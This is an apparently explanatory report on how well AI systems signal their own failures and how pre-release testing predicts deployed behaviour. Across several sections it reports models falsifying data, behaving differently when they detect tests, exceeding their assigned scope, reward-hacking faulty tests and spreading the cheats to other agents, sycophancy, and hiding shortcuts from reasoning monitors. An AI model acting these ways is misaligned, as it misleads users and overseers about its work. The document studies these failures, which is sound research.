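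Communication that depends on discretion is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's agents succeed at 69% of their communication tasks, compared with 25% for serving code. But BARC-Bench shows that an agent can send the right message to the right people and still disclose something it should have kept private, so the 69% figure is not enough. A company that gives an agent access to its email would need to count those disclosures separately, over repeated attempts, each time it changes the model.

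## Whether an AI system can tell when it is about to fail

Repeated tests can show a company how often an agent fails and on which kinds of job. Stopping a particular job from going wrong also requires a warning before anyone acts on the result. Developers can get such a warning from the system itself in several ways, but how useful the warning is depends heavily on the task.

### Sources of warning

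A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Low probabilities for the tokens it writes are the simplest sign that it may be about to fail. A developer can average these probabilities over the answer, look for the least likely token, or measure the gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely tokens at each step.

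Rudner and Toner give two reasons not to read a model's confidence scores as the chance of being right. Training rewards accurate outputs rather than accurate probabilities, so answers scored at 99.9% may be right no more often than answers scored at 95%. A classifier also has to divide 100% among the answers on its list, so a program that reads handwritten postcodes must pick a digit even if the image shows a squashed bug. Language adds a further problem because a model can divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which makes each wording look doubtful even though the fact is not in doubt.

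Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in Nature in 2024, gets around this by comparing meanings. In its simplest form, the developer asks the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. If every answer means Paris, there is one group and the entropy is 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe asking the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday. It gave three different dates, all wrong. With a third of the answers in each group, the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible for three answers.

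Disagreement among a model's answers can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. If it had answered "2" every time, the entropy of its answers would have been 0.

Asking repeatedly also takes more computation, and simpler methods can do as well. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compares four methods on 200 trivia questions, using two models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. One method only counts how many words the repeated answers share. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a better score than a wrong one.

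| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Contradictions between answers | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Token margin | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.69 | 0.89 |

All the methods did better than guessing, but the differences between them could be due to chance. The best method for one model was not the best for the other, so a developer has to test them on the model in question.

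A developer can also ask the model how confident it is, which works even with commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested this on hard research questions that agents answered by searching the web. In four of six combinations of model and benchmark, the agents' final stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than semantic entropy did.

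People with access to a model's internals can look there for signs of error. As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers record these for many questions, note which answers were right, and train a small classifier to predict errors from the hidden states. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.86 for such a classifier. The classifier's rate of declining to answer unnecessarily was 13%, compared with 32% for a simpler rule.

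Hidden states can contain information that a model's own answer lacks. *CLOSE* (2026) describes asking a model that interprets images whether an object it had mentioned was in the picture. When mentions were grouped by similar confidence, adding the model's hidden states helped separate real objects from invented ones within groups. On one set of photographs, the AUROC within these groups rose from 0.49–0.87 to 0.60–0.90. Developers of commercial models can use this method, but their customers usually can't.

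Another kind of detector checks whether the input is unfamiliar. Developers can train a system to show high uncertainty on a second set of training data that differs from the first, or they can train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. The predictions will probably match on familiar inputs and may differ on unfamiliar ones. Rudner and Toner warn that neither method is dependable. A scan reader trained to flag known types of image corruption may not flag scans from another hospital's equipment, and several models may give the same wrong answer.

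Unfamiliar cases are also not always the ones a system gets wrong. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, trained classifiers to spot the exceptional cases on which a film recommendation system makes large errors. Their AUROC fell from 0.71 to about 0.62 when the data changed, since a case that was exceptional in the old data may be ordinary in the new data.

### Choosing when to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers only if its confidence c is at least some threshold t. Two quantities describe the result:

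coverage(t) = P(c ≥ t)

error(t) = P(wrong | c ≥ t)

Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and the error rate is measured only among those cases. The system described earlier gave 50 jobs a confidence of 98% and completed 49 of them, and gave another 50 a confidence of 62% and completed 31. With a confidence threshold of 50%, its coverage is 100% and its error rate is 20%. With a threshold of 90%, its coverage falls to 50% and its error rate to 2%.

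Any system can reduce its errors by declining to answer more often, so an error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers. A risk-coverage curve plots the error at every level of coverage. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) uses the area under this curve to compare models without choosing a threshold. A smaller area is better.

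Raising the threshold doesn't always reduce the error rate. Suppose a system completes 48 of the 50 jobs where its confidence is between 80% and 90%, but only 40 of the 50 where its confidence is higher. A threshold of 80% accepts all 100 jobs, with an error rate of 12%, while a threshold of 90% accepts only the second 50, with an error rate of 20%. Doku proves that a higher threshold never makes accuracy worse if and only if no band of confidence has better accuracy than all the cases above it combined. This is because accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy within the band and the accuracy above it.

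Whether this condition holds depends on why the system is unsure. Film recommendations are less dependable for people who have rated few films, so the number of ratings is a reasonable measure of confidence. But someone who rated hundreds of films years ago may have different tastes now. When Doku trained a system on older ratings and tested it on newer ones, raising the number of ratings required for a recommendation backfired as often as declining cases at random. Measures that accounted for the age of the ratings did better but didn't remove the problem.

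### A guarantee for familiar cases

Conformal prediction can turn a rough score into a statistical guarantee. The system gives a list of answers instead of just one, and the list contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Suppose a program scores how badly each possible diagnosis fits a scan. Its developer takes 99 scans with known diagnoses, notes the score of each correct diagnosis, and finds the 95th lowest score. For a new scan, the program lists every diagnosis that scores no higher than this. If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. That score therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, which would put the correct diagnosis on the list.

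The guarantee holds however poor the program is, but a poor program gives longer lists. A doctor might accept a list with one diagnosis but examine the patient again if the list has four.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the 100 scans would be equally likely to arrive in any order. It also holds only on average across patients. Suppose nine tenths of the patients have common conditions, for which the list is right 99% of the time, and the rest have rare ones, for which it is right 59% of the time. The list is then right 95% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59), as guaranteed, but it is wrong 41% of the time for patients with rare conditions.

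If the hospital becomes a specialist centre and half its patients have rare conditions, the list will be right only 79% of the time (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.59), and the program's output may not show that the guarantee no longer holds. Rudner and Toner point out that such changes are often impossible to detect, and that the assumption fails in the situations where people most want a warning.

Researchers have developed methods that keep recalibrating an uncertainty score as the data change. Doku objects that this won't help if the score reflects the wrong kind of uncertainty, such as when it counts a user's old film ratings after their taste has changed.

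### Why language models guess

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain why language models often give a false answer instead of admitting they don't know. Part of the cause is the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely encountered. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

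Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher on average than one that declines, even if its guesses are rarely right. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

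They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of one point, 75% requires three and 90% requires nine. With the three-point penalty, a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should decline.

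This rule rewards a model for using its confidence well but doesn't make that confidence accurate. A model that wrongly treats every answer as 95% certain would still answer every question. Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty added to the main benchmarks rather than to specialised tests of false answers, because developers compete on the main ones.

### Models that decline more often

Two of OpenAI's models show the effect of the marking scheme. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions on the factual test SimpleQA and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. An ordinary leaderboard would rank o4-mini higher, because it got 24% right against 22%. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini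 −4.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses this penalty. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the current version, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores.

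The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, rather than among all questions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all questions incorrectly. But its net score is not among the top three, which implies that it answered at most about half of the questions correctly.

Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, the highest of any model, and about 22% wrong. Of the questions each model answered, Carbon got about 7% wrong and Fable 24%, leaving aside partly correct answers. With a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer, Carbon would still score above zero and Fable would score about −130, although Fable might decline to answer more questions if its instructions stated the penalty.

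Carbon's choice of when to decline must contain a good deal of information about whether it would be wrong. If it declined at random, it would be about as accurate on the questions it declined as on those it answered, and would get about 93% right if it answered everything, but no model gets more than 68%.

Newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, against 65.4% for Fable 5. But when it didn't get a question right, it more often gave a wrong answer instead of declining (72.6% of the time, against 63.6%). These differences cancelled out in the models' net scores.

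### Agents that judge their own work

An agent's work is harder to judge than a short answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. One agent wrote the change, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The second agent could read the code but not the test results.

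| Model | Actual success | Predicted after review | AUROC before work began | AUROC after ordinary review | AUROC after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were far too confident, and an ordinary review barely separated good changes from bad ones. It gave 72% of the failed changes at least a 70% chance of success. With only 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are uncertain (GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.58 could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.70), so the differences between columns may be due to chance. Still, all three models did slightly better before seeing the proposed change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

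Telling the reviewer to look for bugs sometimes helped. One change that failed was meant to add a missing field to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out. Across all three models, ordinary reviewers were at least 70% confident in 72% of the failed changes, while bug-hunting reviewers were that confident in 45% of them.

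For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt only lowered every estimate by about the same amount. A developer can do this more easily by rescaling the estimates to match past results. Rescaling cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to one, but it left the AUROC at 0.58. If a well-calibrated reviewer separates successes from failures this poorly, it has to give most changes an estimate close to the average of 35%, which is little help in choosing which ones to check.

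A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

These models are about a year old. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested mostly older ones on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would pass. More capable models were generally no better at this, except that Anthropic's Claude models improved with each generation.

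Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from their failures. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model had a 50% chance of being able to complete each contract. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those it could complete would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no profit. Both models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were inaccurate. Sonnet's AUROC, which measures how well it distinguished contracts it could complete from those it couldn't, did not improve, so its gain came mostly from greater caution.

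A test from October suggests that stronger models are less overconfident. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their chance of success on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2, a leading open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

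Suvarna and colleagues also had each model pick the best of 32 attempts at a task. On the easier of their two benchmarks, a random choice would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect choice 85%. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 65% of the time and the small models' about 55%. GLM-5.2 was much better than chance at recognising good work, but it still missed nearly half of the possible gain over random choice. Better estimates of the overall success rate don't guarantee that a model can pick out its failures. In the Princeton study, too, calibration improved but discrimination did not always improve.

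### Warnings partway through a job

A warning is most useful early, before an agent has spent hours on a job or done damage. In Li and colleagues' tests of five open models on web research and expert-level questions, agents stated their confidence after every step. At the end of a job, this confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. All were still below 0.70 at 90% of the way through, and combining them didn't help.

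The reason appears to be that agents often change direction. On one of the benchmarks, 87% of runs included at least one change of approach, and the average was 8.5. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then rose to 95% after it found the right man. The early figures were for searches the agent later abandoned. Li and colleagues recommend letting research agents finish and starting again if the final confidence is low, which worked better in their tests than interrupting them.

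Their final AUROC of 0.85 is much higher than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished code. This may be partly because an agent can check a name against each clue in the question, whereas code that looks right can still fail tests the reviewer can't run.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked the agents to estimate their chance of success during the work. Confidence fell over the course of 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the size of the fall was not clearly related to whether the run succeeded. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 percentage points on average) than in runs that failed (38 points), the opposite of what a useful warning would show. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, below its success rate of 27%. Stopping an agent whenever its confidence fell would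 have ended successful runs as well as failed ones.

Developers can train an agent to give better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at each step according to

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the whole job succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is highest when c equals p, so honest estimates earn more than boasts. On recorded runs of household tasks, text adventures and online shopping, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85.

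Step number and output length explain some of that gain. A formula that used only these two did as well or better in two of the three settings. After Hathidara removed the effects of both, the trained agent's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, and the untrained agent's was still near chance. In further training on live household tasks, the agent learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

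Even so, a warning about which tasks a model is likely to fail could catch many failures, because about two thirds of GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts in ShellBench were on tasks it never solved in three tries. But Hathidara trained small models in simple settings, and nobody has yet shown that this training works as well for a leading model on jobs that last hours.

### Asking the model or reading its record

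A developer might also want to know how a model tends to behave, such as whether it gives in when a user objects to a correct answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured such tendencies in nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then asked each model to predict how often it would show them in different situations. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

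| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own past results | 0.19 |
| An outside model, from the same results | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, from the same questions, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

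The outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, is older than several of the models it was predicting, but it made better use of their past results than they did. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a typical AI agent. The newest models were no better at describing themselves than the small ones.

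This study is about general tendencies, so a model's confidence in a particular answer could still be useful. In the part that tested knowledge, a given model's results across subjects had a correlation of 0.83 with the average results of other models. A developer who wants to know where a new model will do badly is better off looking at where other models did badly than asking the new model.

### Signs in written reasoning

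Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A developer can check it, by hand or with a program, for signs of trouble such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task. This reasoning can give an earlier and more specific warning than a confidence score, but only if the model writes down what it is going to do.

Training can remove this warning. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by taking them without mentioning them. Anyone who read only the reasoning would see fewer shortcuts and might mistake that for progress.

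Hathidara's method avoids this problem because it rewards an agent for judging its chances correctly, whether they are good or bad. Developers who want to keep using written reasoning as a warning have to fix the behaviour without interfering with the reasoning. Even then, reasoning that shows no sign of trouble is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model may take a shortcut without mentioning it.

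### Where a warning can be relied on

For short factual answers, the warnings are already good enough to use. The best models decline most of the questions they would get wrong, and a company can choose a model that declines more if errors would do serious damage. The models still make some confident errors, and about one in 14 of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers to hard questions is wrong. A company that can't accept that error rate needs an outside check, such as looking the fact up.

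The strongest evidence is for narrow classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of options. *GLiDE*, by Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), describes their company's model for decisions such as where to send a request or which tool to use. On hidden tests run by the AI company Hugging Face, the model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of two percentage points, compared with four to eight for five rivals. The hidden tests included subjects absent from the public ones. The training for knowledge questions included "I don't know" as an option, which partly addresses the problem of having to choose an answer when none fits. A company could reasonably set a confidence threshold for such a model, but it would still have to keep checking recent cases against the correct answers, because neither good calibration nor a conformal guarantee is sure to hold if the cases change.

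AI agents can't yet be relied on to warn that they will fail at a long task. An agent's confidence at the end of a task is useful for research questions with a checkable answer, but it was nearly useless for code in Kaddour and colleagues' tests. Estimates made partway through are poor for both. Newer models may do better, but the published tests of this kind don't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Until they do, a company will usually learn more from an agent's record on similar jobs and from independent tests of the finished work than from asking the agent whether it succeeded.

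## Whether testing before release shows where a system will fail

Agents judge their own work on long tasks poorly, so developers rely heavily on tests before release. A test result predicts what will happen in use only if the test cases resemble real ones and the scoring is correct. The test must also be large enough to catch rare failures, and the system must behave the same way in use as it did in the test.

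### Cases the tests did not include

Developers usually test a system on data they held back from training. Lohn points out that they almost always draw this test data at random from the same collection as the training data, but a system in use also receives other kinds of input. In Lohn's experiments, performance fell gradually as inputs became less like the training data. A gradual decline is less dangerous than a sudden collapse, but it gives engineers no clear boundary beyond which to stop using the system.

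A system can score much lower in an independent test than in its developer's own. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The program missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Differences between the patients may explain only part of the gap, because Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently.

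Epic released a new version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 61% of hospitals using predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on local data. A hospital also has to repeat the check because its patients and treatments change.

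AI agents face a similar shift when their tools stop working properly. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, made some tool calls fail or stall at random. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71% of the general office tasks in all three attempts when its tools worked, and 57% when 60% of calls failed or stalled. The share it solved at least once fell only from 81% to 77%, so a tester who counted a task as solved after one success would have missed most of the decline in reliability.

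### Familiar questions and faulty scoring

Language models learn from internet text, which can include test questions and their answers, so a model may recall an answer that it couldn't have worked out. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, measured this by writing about 1,200 new problems to match a popular benchmark. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions tended to have larger drops. The accuracy of the leading models of the time dropped little.

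Mistakes in running or scoring a test can also make its results misleading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published at the model's release on 3 September, gave incorrect scores for health questions because of a misconfigured test. OpenAI corrected them on 22 September.

Many developers use an AI model to judge agents' work, but the judge can miss serious faults. Ye and colleagues compared one such judge with a grading system that also used fixed rules, such as checking whether the agent had called a forbidden function. Across more than 2,000 runs by five models, the judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) that the combined system found. It was better at detecting when an agent had failed to recover from a tool error, missing 15 of 118 cases (13%).

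The judge missed 12 of the 27 violations (44%) even though it had the whole conversation, including every tool call, and the code of the rules. It lacked only the server logs and a copy of the final files. When Ye and colleagues added the full logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. Running the rules as a program did help, because the judge applied them unreliably and sometimes explained violations away. With only 27 violations, the true share the judge misses could be anywhere from about 28% to 63%. Fixed rules catch only the kinds of violation that someone thought to write a rule for.

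### Failures too rare to appear

As models improve, developers need larger tests to find the remaining failures. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave OpenAI's models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and its successor GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. A 100-run test of Astra would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified data (0.9983^100).

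A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. At a billion conversations a day, it would occur about 100 times. Testing can easily miss such a failure because it covers too few cases, which is also why testing cannot establish aviation's one-in-a-billion standard.

### When the system changes

Companies often update AI systems after release, and each update can introduce a failure that the original tests were not designed to detect. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions.

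*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks OpenAI made before releasing a model update. OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and safety, asked experts to try the model, and gave the update to a small share of users. The test scores looked good and the users liked it. Some of the experts felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

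The trial with users was poorly suited to finding sycophancy, because people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the training and the trial both favoured answers that users liked. OpenAI thinks the ratings weakened the influences that had limited flattery. It later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the scores were good.

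Failure rates can also change while the same model stays in service. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed between that model and the next. The cause is uncertain, because OpenAI adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods and users' requests may also have changed.

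A company that builds an agent on someone else's model has more parts to keep track of. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes that banks tie each claim of reliability to an exact combination of model, software, tools and access rights. Each claim would have an expiry date and a list of changes that cancel it or require new tests. If a bank tested an agent that could only read accounts and later let it make payments, the old results would no longer support the claim.

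### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will make its developer overconfident. Suppose it breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it classifies as real use and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies every case correctly, the developer will measure a failure rate of 1%, but customers will experience a rate of 10%.

Models are very good at telling conventional tests from real use when asked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own work into the two groups. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style wording or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

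A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works on a task, so researchers also read its written reasoning. GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in tests for misbehaviour, depending on the group of tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Some newer models have higher rates. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of its test runs at one setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 51% at a setting that allowed more reasoning. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not treat Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about how the model will behave. Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being evaluated significantly more often than its earlier models. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios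 for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent the model's real behaviour (quoted in Willison, 2025).

It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. In a simulation of office coding work, OpenAI's monitor flagged 53% fewer serious problems for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had voiced suspicion that it was being tested, the reduction was 57%. Voiced suspicion therefore does not explain Astra's advantage, although a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

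A model that suspects it is being tested might even look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra sometimes went outside its assigned scope in simulated cybersecurity exercises, while often considering that the setting might not be real. AISI could not tell whether Astra would do the same if it believed the consequences were real. Astra also did this far less often when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access (2 of 500 runs) than when they did not mention it (60 of 499).

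### Agents that see each other's work

Developers have mostly tested agents one at a time, but many agents now work in teams and read each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the fault.

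| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An empty team record, with a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

A developer who tested each of these agents alone would have expected little cheating. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that saw a cheat then cheated themselves. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent more cheating if other agents can still read it.

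Vaid also ran networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one experiment with teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after one warning and two after a second. A warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, and 82% of agents still cheated.

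Part of the effect also appears in agents working alone. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told. A developer could find some of these failures without running a whole team, by giving one agent the instructions and shared records it would have in a team. Vaid recommends that tests include other agents' graded work.

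The results also varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

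But cheating can start without a planted example. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Other agents audited the fakes and filed complaints. skybrian writes in *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* that nobody was monitoring the complaint box.

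### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Developers can sometimes estimate how often a failure will occur before they see it happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring how likely a model is to fail on individual requests. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still have a small chance of complying if asked again. Developers can estimate that chance by asking many times, or calculate the chance of a particular answer from the model's token probabilities.

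The method uses the riskiest requests in the sample. Let Q(n) be the chance of failure that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. They fit these to the ten riskiest requests in the test and then extend the curve to larger values of n.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. One in 100 has a chance of failure above e^(−16), or about one in nine million, and one in 1,000 has a chance above e^(−8), or about one in 3,000. The exponent halves as the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, one request in 10,000 will have a chance above e^(−4), or about 2%, and one in 100,000 will have a chance above e^(−2), or about 14%. The developer can therefore expect a substantial risk of failure at 100,000 requests, even if the model refused every request in the test.

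Even a small risk per request can add up over many requests, as it does over the steps of a long job.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models by forecasting the riskiest of up to 90,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their sample sizes. The method underestimated the risk about a third of the time, while a simpler statistical model did so 72% of the time.

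With an estimate within a factor of ten, a developer can tell whether to expect a failure about once a day or once a year. But the method works only for behaviour the developer has already thought to measure. It also depends on requests in use coming from the same source as those in the test, which may not be the case if attackers adapt or customers find new uses. Jones and colleagues extended their forecasts to at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models receive billions of requests a day.

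### Predictions compared with what happened

OpenAI has published the most direct evidence on whether a developer can predict failure rates. Williams and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. An AI grader checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind as the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checked real conversations to test the forecast.

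OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, but reconstructed forecasts for earlier models afterwards. The paper reports that forecasts of how often a fault would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

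Among faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts also correctly predicted whether the fault would become more or less common 84% of the time. For the faults that OpenAI's older tests also covered, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests consist of difficult conversations in which previous models had misbehaved, so they are useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use.

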